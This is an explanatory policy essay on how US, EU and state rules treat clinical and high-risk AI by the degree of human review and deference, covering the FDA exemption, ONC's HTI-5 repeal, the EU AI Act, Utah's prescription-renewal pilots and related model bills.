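After the developer explains the basis for a recommendation, the clinician still has to read the explanation, understand it, notice any error and change her mind. Suppose clinicians open the explanation for 40% of the software's wrong recommendations and spot the error in half of those. The explanations then help them catch 20% of the errors. Clinicians may catch others by themselves, but the explanations don't help with the remaining 80%, even if the software meets all of the FDA's criteria.

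Experiments often show people the explanation directly, so they don't have to choose to open it. Even then, explanations did little or nothing to protect people from wrong advice in the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues and by Schemmer and colleagues, or in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Only the study by Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians on biased recommendations, but an explanation can plausibly persuade a doctor as well as inform her.

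The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues is closer to what the FDA wants, because physicians could consult the sources behind each AI answer. When physicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they almost always kept their answer if they saw no support for the AI's. But in nearly half of these cases, they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer. Sources therefore seem to help doctors who can tell when the AI's answer is unsupported, but many of these physicians apparently couldn't tell, or had already been persuaded.

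More time may not be enough to protect physicians from flawed recommendations either. In the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, and flawed ChatGPT recommendations still lowered their scores. ChatGPT's recommendations did not come with the documentation that the FDA recommends, so the trial doesn't directly test software that meets the criteria.

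The kind of information probably matters. A description of the training data can help a hospital decide, for example, whether to trust a sepsis model for children, but it rarely reveals that a particular recommendation is wrong. If anything, good validation results give a doctor a reason to accept it. A note that the model had no recent white blood cell count is much more useful at the bedside, because the doctor then knows what to check. The trial of traffic-light warnings by Qazi, Ali and colleagues supports this, since warnings about individual recommendations improved physicians' scores.

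The 2026 guidance takes a small step in this direction. The FDA now advises developers to avoid overloading clinicians and to put the information most relevant to the decision first. But it also accepts a summary of the software's "general approach," whereas in 2022 it asked for the "logic or methods." That summary may suit a busy doctor but give too little detail to a hospital specialist who wants to examine the model before the hospital buys it.

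An FDA official confirmed in March that software that uses a large language model can also qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. Whether it does will be difficult to judge, because a language model can write a convincing rationale for a wrong recommendation as well as for a right one, and a doctor can review that rationale without learning how the model reached its answer.

The independent-review criterion is still worth having because clinicians can't check reasons they aren't given, and disclosure also helps hospitals choose products and investigate mistakes. But meeting the criterion shows only that independent judgment is possible, so doctors may still defer to an exempt product.

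### Intended use and actual use

Under the Cures Act, the exemption depends on what the software is intended to do, regardless of how people use it once a hospital installs it. Suppose two hospitals buy the discharge software that lists options. Surgeons at one read the reasons and often choose something other than the top suggestion, while surgeons at the other accept the top suggestion every time. The software is exempt at both hospitals, but under Colorado's test this difference in practice could matter a great deal.

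A test based on intended use and design is practical because developers can apply it before they sell the software, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether clinicians actually review the recommendations.

The FDA could test the design more rigorously without a change in the law. It already says that developers may need usability testing to see whether their software enables independent review, and it may ask for the results if it has doubts. But it has no specific recommendations on what the testing should demonstrate. A sensible option would be to have clinicians review software output containing planted errors, with only half of the clinicians seeing the explanations. If both groups catch the same share of errors, the explanations probably aren't enabling much review. A small developer might find this test expensive, although it would cost far less than a clinical trial.

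Evidence from real use would be better still. Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older Americans, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, so they clearly weren't just confirming its output. This is insurance software rather than clinical decision support. Similar records from hospitals would show how often doctors depart from an exempt product's recommendations, but the exemption doesn't require anyone to keep them.

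### The disclosure rules and their repeal

A separate set of federal rules has helped clinicians and hospitals find out what lies behind a prediction. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which belongs to the same federal department as the FDA, runs a certification program for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes." These include:

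- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use, intended patients and known risks;
- the data behind it and how well it performs;
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes these rules as the closest the US had come to requiring a "model card," a standard label that explains how a developer trained and tested a model. Developers also had to look for and reduce risks to fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns throughout a tool's life. These duties applied to predictive tools regardless of whether the FDA considered them devices or how much clinicians deferred to them.

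ONC removed both duties in its HTI-5 rule, which it announced on October 26, 2026. The duties end on December 28. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* explains that the agency had proposed to drop 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the final version drops only 14 and revises seven. The final rule still ends the model cards, as proposed.

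ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the HTI-5 rule, presents the changes as reducing burdens and supporting innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency gave three reasons for ending the AI duties: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. The department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save \$1.55 billion.

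A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers of model cards had always been the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, not bedside clinicians. The California Attorney General (2026) had argued in a February letter that model cards show whether a system could produce biased or incorrect conclusions, for example by describing its training data.

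The commenters have the better argument. A safety committee might open a model card once, learn that the developer never tested the tool on children, and keep it out of the pediatric ward. That would protect thousands of patients but barely change a count of how often people open the cards. Low readership among clinicians may also be partly a result of the design. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that developers could put the information behind a link or a menu instead of on the main screen. A doctor who never clicks on a link might still read a short warning next to the score.

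ONC's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's. ONC is leaving safety partly to the FDA, which exempts software on the assumption that clinicians will use the information provided to review its recommendations. Yet ONC is ending the model cards because clinicians rarely look at them. The two positions don't directly contradict each other, since the FDA also wants developers to provide facts about the individual patient, which clinicians may read more often. But if ONC is right that clinicians rarely look at model cards, the FDA should be less confident that background documentation keeps clinicians from relying primarily on software.

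The two agencies' changes can affect the same product. At the end of 2025, a 30-day sepsis score in a certified health record was a device under the FDA's guidance, and users were entitled to its source attributes. The attributes become optional on December 28, 2026. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

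Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for tools outside the FDA's device review. This is slightly overstated, because a developer that hides the basis for its recommendations still loses the exemption, and the FDA's leniency toward single outputs depends on the same disclosure. But developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have disclosed enough. Hospitals can protect themselves by requiring disclosure of the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and asking for them again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the developer chooses to disclose.

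## The EU's technical definition, with deference as exemption and duty

Like the US rules on medical software, the EU's AI Act is meant to let developers tell before a sale whether it covers their product. But coverage under the Act depends first on how the software works, and only then on what it is for. After that, deference can affect whether a system is exempt, and it is also a risk that the system's human overseers must be able to guard against.

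The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and include risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Software sold on its own is high-risk if:

1. it meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1);
2. its developer, which the Act calls the "provider," intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or examining asylum claims;
3. it does not qualify for an exemption in Article 6(3), for systems that don't materially influence decisions.

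(A separate route covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.)

### What counts as inference

Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD's definition, so a system must have some autonomy and infer how to generate its outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, but most exclude very little. For example, a program has enough autonomy if it produces a recommendation by itself from data someone typed in, and the ability to learn after release is optional. Inference is therefore the element that separates AI from other software, and the Commission calls it "indispensable."

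To infer in the Act's sense, a system has to derive *how* to produce its outputs, which mostly happens while developers are building it. A calculator gets outputs from inputs without doing this. Recital 12 names two kinds of techniques that make inference possible: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches," which reason from knowledge that people have encoded. The recital excludes systems that only carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons."

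The guidelines describe four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or using an ordinary spreadsheet;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that rates positions with a preset formula;
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's;
- systems that improve or speed up established optimization methods, among which the Commission counts "linear or logistic regression."

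The mention of regression makes the retail chain's statistical model harder to classify. The model learned from labeled records of past employees, which the guidelines describe as supervised learning, so it is probably AI. But if it is a plain logistic regression, its developer could argue that it belongs with the established methods. The guidelines also treat many years of use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. By that standard, the decades-old statistics behind Britain's 2020 exam grades might not have counted as AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think SCHUFA's credit scoring is unlikely to meet the definition, although its scores can be automated decisions under the GDPR.

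Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticized the draft guidelines for choosing examples with no obvious logic and for magnifying the recital's contradictions about rules written by people. The final guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

### An asylum system with hand-written rules

The contradiction matters most for systems that make serious decisions by simple means. In the asylum example from *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, a system that learned its method is AI, but one that directly applies hand-written rules isn't. A purely logical system that first works out a method for deciding claims and then applies it would also be AI, but the paper expresses doubt that such a system can exist, and the logicians consulted did not support the idea.

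The Commission's later guidelines blur this boundary. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because these systems draw conclusions about a patient's symptoms from knowledge that doctors encoded. An asylum program that applies caseworkers' encoded knowledge to the facts of a claim looks much the same.

| How the system decides asylum claims | *AI Act for the Working Programmer* | European Commission guidelines |
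|---|---|---|
| It learned a method from data | AI | AI |
| It works out a method by logic, then applies it | AI, if such a system can exist | Probably AI |
| It directly applies rules that people wrote | Not AI | Not AI if it follows fixed instructions, but probably AI if it counts as an expert system |

Suppose a ministry's program rejects every applicant who comes from a listed country and applied more than a year after arriving, and officials confirm all its decisions. Because the program follows fixed instructions, the Act's high-risk duties would almost certainly not apply to it, no matter how many people were wrongly sent home as a result. The duties would apply to a machine-learning system even if officials often overruled it.

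A reasonable argument for excluding hand-written rules is that someone chose each one, and a claimant's lawyer can read it and challenge it in court. This argument holds for a two-line program but is much weaker for one with thousands of interacting rules. The legal scholar Krönke, whom *AI Act for the Working Programmer* cites, argues that the Act should cover complex rule-based systems because they can be as opaque as other AI. Even a simple rule may go unchallenged for years if the people it affects don't know it exists.

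### The exemption for systems that do not influence decisions

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explicitly state that adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification of an AI system that its developer intends for a listed use, because a reviewer can't change what the system is for. The retail chain's "reading office" and "approving office" would therefore get the same classification, although the GDPR and California's rules treat them differently.

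A developer can still claim the exemption in Article 6(3) if the system is intended only to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improve the result of work that a person has completed, for instance by polishing a finished text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
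- prepare for an assessment, for instance by finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim.

The draft tells developers to read these conditions narrowly and to ask whether the system would "materially influence" the outcome. Colorado's law uses almost the same phrase, but its presumption depends on how an output was used in an actual decision, whereas the EU exemption depends on the task the developer intends. Under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case can't count as preparatory, even if officials routinely ignore it. The draft in effect presumes deference from the kind of output, and the developer can't rebut that presumption by showing that officials think for themselves.

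The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their reliability or performance at work. This excludes almost any tool that scores job applicants. It can also exclude tools that monitor recruiters. In one of the Commission's examples, software checks whether recruiters' decisions depart from company policy, which might have qualified as detecting patterns. The software remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' own characteristics.

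Laux and Ruschemeier object that the exemption overlooks automation bias. A developer may intend a tool only to support a decision, but people can still rely on it too much. The draft partly addresses this by requiring "meaningful and comprehensive" review before a pattern detector's findings can affect a completed assessment. It also does not count case-specific recommendations as preparatory.

Errors of omission are harder to deal with. Recital 53 lists searching among the preparatory tasks. Suppose an asylum official uses AI to search a 300-page file for evidence of torture, and the tool misses the only medical report that mentions it. She may never read that report, so the tool could change the outcome without recommending anything. Under the draft, software that filters out or hides documents does not qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but a search tool that fails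 to find a document could still qualify as preparatory.

Such a tool would also fall outside the Act's rule on automation bias, which applies only to high-risk systems. A developer that assumes its tool won't influence anyone thus has no duty under the Act to help users resist its influence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that developers should have to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption. This seems sensible and would add little work, since developers already have to write down their reasons.

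### The duty to keep overseers aware

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on the system automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find little in the Act's history to explain why it names only this one, when people can also be biased against algorithms.

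Their main criticism is that the duty falls only on the developer. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles, how much training they get and whether anyone holds them accountable, all of which can affect automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers share the duty for the causes they control.

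They also worry that developers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. A notice probably wouldn't do much to prevent automation bias, since neither the explanations given to Skitka's students nor the AI training of Qazi's physicians reliably prevented it. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a developer should have to check whether its measures work.

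A violation would be hard to prove. One bad decision rarely shows that the reviewer was biased, and re-enacting the review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. People may also disagree about which decision was correct. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring tool's developer promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the developer's test, but the employer may still consider it fair. With numbers this small, inviting one more woman would have closed the gap.

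Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, regulators will have to depend on experts who examine the conditions of review, for instance by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. This may be too pessimistic. A planted-error test with 50 cases would cost much less than re-enacting a whole process and would roughly show how often reviewers accept mistakes, though it couldn't show that automation bias decided a particular applicant's case.

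Overcorrection is also a risk. A developer that wants to look compliant could attach so many warnings about reliability to its product that reviewers reject good advice. This would harm the deployer and the people whom the reviewers then judge wrongly. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, not just research on automation bias.

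### Does human oversight legitimize bad tools?

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Laux and Ruschemeier cite. He argues that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies therefore, he says, legitimize faulty tools without correcting them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

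Suppose an asylum ministry buys a model that underestimates the danger in one country. When critics object, the ministry answers that an official reviews every case. If the officials nearly always defer to the model, their review hardly improves the decisions, though it makes the purchase easier to defend.

Oversight sometimes works, as it did for the call screeners in Allegheny County and the physicians who saw traffic-light warnings, so Green's claim about people's abilities doesn't hold everywhere. But these cases don't justify assuming that oversight will work in an untested setting, which is why Green would require evidence.

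A better defense of the AI Act is that, besides requiring oversight, it gives developers of high-risk systems duties on data, risk management and accuracy, which they can't escape by adding a reviewer. Green's objection is therefore more damaging to laws that exempt decisions from their main rules when a human is involved, as in California and under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Oversight may also have a purpose other than accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have chosen to tolerate some human mistakes so that people still make the decisions. That is a legitimate choice, but it does little to answer Green's objection, because an official who always defers to the system isn't really making the decision.

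### Compared with a deference test

The EU's approach gives many developers more certainty before a sale. A company that builds a neural network to rank job applicants knows that the network will be classified as high-risk under the Act, whoever buys it. According to the European Commission, the classification depends on the developer's stated purpose, including any stated in its advertising and instructions. Under a deference test, the same company would have to guess how its customers' recruiters will behave.

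Developers of older statistical tools and expert systems may not know whether their products count as AI. General-purpose products are also hard to classify. Under the draft, a chatbot that its developer presents as suitable for almost anything is high-risk unless the developer consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. If the developer excludes them properly and an employer still uses the chatbot to rank applicants, the employer can take on the developer's duties.

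A deference test is clearly better than Article 3(1) at covering simple rule systems. It would cover the Idaho benefits formula and the asylum ministry's two-line program, both of which probably fall outside the Article's definition. The EU could also cover them without measuring deference, by applying its list of high-risk uses to all software. The Act would then cover many harmless spreadsheets in benefits offices, though the exemption for procedural and preparatory tasks would exclude some.

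The EU's rules are harder to avoid in the ways that have troubled New York City. Reweighting or splitting a tool's score wouldn't avoid the AI Act, since the weights are irrelevant and the European Commission would assess the parts of a split system together. A developer could replace its learned model with hand-written rules, but might lose accuracy. If it copied the model's learned weights into a fixed table, the table would arguably still be AI, because how developers built the system also matters under the guidelines.

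A developer that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system, and can fine a developer that misclassified it to avoid the rules. New York City has no equivalent. But a European developer that decides its product isn't AI doesn't have to register it. Because the boundary of Article 3(1) is so unclear, deciding that a product isn't AI may become the easiest way to avoid the Act quietly.

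### When the high-risk duties start

None of this has been tested in practice, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before then, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment also shortens the registration form for exempt systems, but developers still have to register them and document why they consider them exempt.

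The guidelines on classification are also late. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), they were due in February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on May 19. The law firm says there is no formal timetable for adopting them, while the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of the year. The final version, like the draft, will not be binding.

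Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, and developers can go on selling new copies of the same design. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. If a system is intended for public authorities, its developer and the authorities using it have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

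## Clinical AI that acts before a clinician reviews it

Most of the laws described so far assume that a person sees a system's output before it takes effect, even if she barely looks at it. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI system could eventually renew prescriptions before a doctor reviews them. If a doctor checks a renewal a day later or not at all, she hasn't deferred to the system, because she didn't decide whether to renew the prescription. The company delegated that decision to the system. A law that depends on deference therefore needs a rule for cases where review comes late or not at all, and Utah has now drafted one.

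### Utah's three classes

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted the draft on November 24, 2026, after working on it with State Representative Dave Shallenberger. It is meant for the 2027 legislative session and has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone." Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI, which differ in how much a system can do before a clinician steps in:

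- An **assistive** system might write up notes or propose a diagnosis, but a licensed provider must make an "affirmative decision" before anything happens to the patient.
- A **directive** system follows an approved written protocol and acts first, leaving the provider to review the action afterward.
- An **integrated autonomous** system makes diagnoses, treats patients or prescribes drugs "without meaningful review."

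Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract in which the state relaxes particular rules for one company and audits it. A system would therefore need such an agreement unless it counted as assistive.

To be meaningful, a review must happen before the patient receives the output. A licensed provider has to assess "the specific output for the specific individual" and be free to alter or reject it. Five arrangements do not count:

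- reviewing only some of the outputs;
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it;
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is in order, but nothing more;
- a default under which outputs take effect if no clinician intervenes;
- review by someone whose workload, schedule or lack of information prevents a proper judgment of each output.

An inspector could identify most of these from a hospital's written procedures and time stamps, without knowing what any doctor was thinking. Only the rule about workload requires a judgment, since the draft apparently sets no number of outputs per hour. But Utah's definition doesn't guarantee independent decisions, and neither do California's conditions for human involvement. Flawed advice misled the physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial, who would probably have met Utah's definition.

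The classes also seem to overlap. A doctor who approves 400 outputs in an afternoon has made 400 affirmative decisions, which suggests an assistive system, but she hasn't meaningfully reviewed any of them, which suggests an autonomous one. It would make sense to treat the system as autonomous, because otherwise a company could avoid the stricter rules by paying someone to approve outputs without reviewing them. The legislature should say so explicitly.

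### The Doctronic prescription pilot

Doctronic is a company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, patients pay \$4 per renewal. The system checks for side effects, allergies and drug interactions, and asks whether the medication still works. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived rules that would have prevented these renewals, and that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

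Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, divides the pilot into three phases, each of which fits a different class in the later draft law:

1. A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The system is assistive, provided the physician has enough time and information.
2. A physician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. The system is directive if it follows an approved protocol.
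3. Physicians check a random sample, which Dinsmore puts at about 10%. The system is probably integrated autonomous, because sampling doesn't count as review.

Doctronic could argue that the system would still be directive in the sampling phase because it follows a protocol that physicians wrote. Doctronic would gain little from this argument, since both classes require an agreement with the state and carry the same liability.

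In April 2026, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Public Citizen supported their concerns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), arguing that a renewal often requires individual judgment, such as whether a patient's condition has changed or laboratory tests are overdue. The state refused because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a reasonable answer if the physician actually reviews each one, but it doesn't justify the later phases. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November that the pilot was still in its initial phase.

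The \$4 fee gives some reason to worry about the quality of review. If a physician costs the company \$120 an hour, the fee covers two minutes of her time and leaves nothing for the software. Doctronic may be willing to lose money during the pilot, but it has a strong incentive to keep reviews short and to reach the phase in which it no longer needs them.

### Earning autonomy through agreement

A system ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check its work before it can move to lighter monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report these rates every month.

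Automation bias can inflate the agreement rate. Suppose the system makes mistakes on 10 of 250 renewals. A physician who catches eight of them and agrees with everything else has an agreement rate of 96.8%, while one who catches only two has a rate of 99.2%. Missing more mistakes therefore makes the system look safer and helps it qualify to act without a physician.

The state analyzes every case in which the physician and the system disagree, but this can't reveal mistakes the physician approved. A better test would have physicians decide a random share of the requests before seeing the system's answer. That would add little work in the first phase, when physicians have to review every request anyway. The state could also plant some wrong recommendations, as long as someone corrected them before they reached a pharmacy.

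The office has already tightened one condition. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 renewals in total, but now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. This is a clear improvement, because the original total might have included hardly any renewals of a rarely used drug. But 250 renewals without a harmful mistake would show only that the true rate of harmful mistakes is probably below 1.2%. At a rate of 1.2%, the system could make 120 harmful mistakes in 10,000 renewals.

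Sampling would catch few of these mistakes in time. Suppose the system makes 20 harmful mistakes in 10,000 renewals. A 10% sample would include two of them on average, with a 12% chance of including none. Sampling can still show over time whether the system is getting worse.

Once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, the pharmacist becomes the last professional who can stop one. The office requires companies to give pharmacists a direct line to a physician, but it also designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, so a pharmacist might assume that the physician has reviewed the request, and defer to the AI system while believing she is deferring to a doctor.

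Legion Health and August AI have followed Doctronic with similar pilots for refills, and Nolla Health may use AI to diagnose and treat mild acne. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, Vaidya (2026) reported in October that three newly approved pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

### Licensing the AI provider

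Utah's agreements don't license a company to practice medicine, but a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would come close to doing so. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would have states license companies that deliver care through AI as a new type of health care provider. A company would normally hold a provisional license for two years, then receive a full one if its system performed at least as well as human benchmarks.

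Whether a company needs a license depends on the system's autonomy and the patient's condition. Advice about chronic conditions is exempt, for example, but a system that treats patients without supervision always requires a license. The table compares how the model act and Utah's draft treat a tool that renews prescriptions for a chronic condition.

| How physicians oversee the renewals | Utah draft | Cicero model act |
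|---|---|---|
| A physician studies each request before approving it | Assistive | Exempt as advice |
| A physician approves 400 requests in an afternoon | Probably integrated autonomous | Arguably exempt as advice |
| Renewals go out unless a physician stops them | Directive or integrated autonomous | License for supervised AI |
| A physician checks each renewal soon afterward | Directive | Probably a license for supervised AI |
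| Physicians check 10% of renewals afterward | Probably integrated autonomous | Probably a license for fully autonomous AI |

The two texts differ most over what supervision means. Under the model act, a system is supervised if a human provider "retains intervening ability." Under Utah's draft, letting outputs go ahead unless a clinician stops them does not count as meaningful review. Utah's position seems better supported, because people often miss errors that an automated system doesn't point out.

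Deference matters in only a few parts of the model act. Advisory AI for critical or time-sensitive conditions needs a license if people reasonably rely on it as a substitute for their own judgment. The act also exempts administrative software unless it "materially influences" clinical work, meaning that it has "a reasonable likelihood of being relied upon to make, modify, or forgo" a clinical decision. Colorado uses almost the same phrase, but the model act's "forgo" makes it clearer that errors of omission count. A scheduling program that leads a clinic to skip a patient's follow-up visit could therefore lose its exemption.

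In an Iowa Legislature bill that used the model act's terms, people who receive AI advice were expected to "review, contextualize, and determine whether and how to act" on it for each patient. In the August version of the model act, the user is expected only to determine how to proceed. This difference could matter in a dispute about a doctor who accepted every suggestion without reading it.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the proposal failed in Idaho and Iowa this year, and that Cicero posted version 2.1 on September 25. ALEC, a network of state legislators that circulates model bills, posted a draft of the same proposal, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate.

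The model act would make it hard for a state to correct a mistake. If officials missed the 90-day deadline for deciding on an application, the company would receive a temporary license based on its own sworn statement that it met the requirements. Officials would also need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board to adopt a rule that materially restricted AI providers' scope of practice. In October, the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a narrower license, which it defines as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity." According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA would license a function, while Cicero would license a provider.

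### Products and conditions of use

Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, rejects the comparison with clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) summarizes his September 24, 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, which offers six principles for overseeing medical AI agents. He calls an agent "a technology product sold for profit" and points out that it can affect more people in a day than any clinician can. He therefore wants independent checks of companies' claims and attention to the conditions of use. For example, an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication may be safe when a patient's own physician recommends it, but riskier if anyone can use it without a physician.

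Sharfstein's example supports regulating a system by its role, since the software is identical in both cases. It also shows that physician oversight matters as well as patient deference. Two patients might follow the agent's instructions equally closely, but only one has a physician who would notice that the dose was making her faint.

California's Senate Bill 903 would set such conditions for psychotherapy. The legislature sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had until September 30 to sign or veto it. Under the text he received, AI may not do any of the following without a licensed professional's review and approval:

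- make therapeutic decisions;
- hold therapeutic conversations with patients;
- assess or diagnose patients, make recommendations or draw up treatment plans;
- identify a patient's emotions or mental state;
- screen patients or sort them by urgency.

An exception covers conversations if the FDA has authorized the system for that use and it complies with federal health privacy law. AI may also score a standard questionnaire and send the result to a professional, but may not decide what the score means. If a patient scores 14 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire, the software may report the 14, but a professional has to decide whether she is depressed and how soon she needs help.

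The bill restricts these tasks however people respond to the AI, so it doesn't require measuring deference. But the professional's approval protects the patient only if the professional thinks it through, so California would still need something like Utah's list of arrangements that don't count. Before the final amendments, TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the bill would create "a clinician bottleneck" in a field already short of workers.

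### Does the test punish accurate tools?

If AI always had to wait for a clinician, some patients would get no review at all. Tanner notes that people can struggle to see a clinician just to renew a prescription, especially where there are few doctors. A patient who runs out of blood pressure pills while waiting for an appointment may be worse off than one whose prescription an AI renewed without anyone checking it.

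There is also growing evidence that AI can outperform the people who would review it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study the company published in Science on October 22, 2026. In the study, generalist physicians and the company's system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

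Suppose a physician reviewed the system's answers to 100 of the emergency cases, and her mistakes were unrelated to the system's. In about 42 cases, only the system would be right, and in about nine, only the physician would be. If she overruled the system in a random third of these cases, she would introduce about 14 errors and fix about three. Her review would help only if she could tell when the system was wrong. The estimate of nine cases is probably too high, since cases that confuse an AI system are likely to confuse doctors too.

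This is a serious argument against requiring review everywhere, but the study supports it only for diagnosis. The cases were simulated, and real patients forget symptoms and miss appointments. Specialists would presumably have done better than generalists on some of the hard cases. The accuracy figures also don't show how dangerous each mistake was. A system that misses a rare cancer less often than doctors do could still make a simple dosing error that any doctor would notice. The study also doesn't test whether Doctronic's system refuses renewals when it should.

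A law that covers only tools to which people defer could nonetheless regulate the wrong ones. Consider two tools that each disagree with doctors 1,000 times:

| | Accurate tool | Poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when it disagrees | 50 times | 600 times |
| Share of its advice that doctors follow | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong advice that doctors follow | 45 times | 120 times |

The table assumes that doctors follow right and wrong advice equally often. A law that covered only tools doctors follow in more than half of disagreements would include the accurate tool and leave out the poor one, which causes more mistakes. The poor tool might not stay on the market for long, but doctors could need years to discover how bad it is.

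This does little harm if coverage only means producing evidence, but Utah's plan could keep even an accurate tool from ever operating freely. The state's agreements last up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, by 12 months each time, and the draft allows directive and autonomous systems only under such agreements. Unless the legislature adds a permanent route, even a system with a perfect record would have to stop after three years or go back to having a clinician review each output first. The Cicero act is better because it lets companies earn a lasting license with evidence. Utah could offer one too, without copying the act's automatic approvals.

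### When juries reward deference

How much doctors defer to AI also depends on what might happen to them in court. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked 652 adults to read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and was sued for malpractice. Nonalgorithmic gives the share who sided with the patient:

- 56.3% when the case involved no AI;
- 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed;
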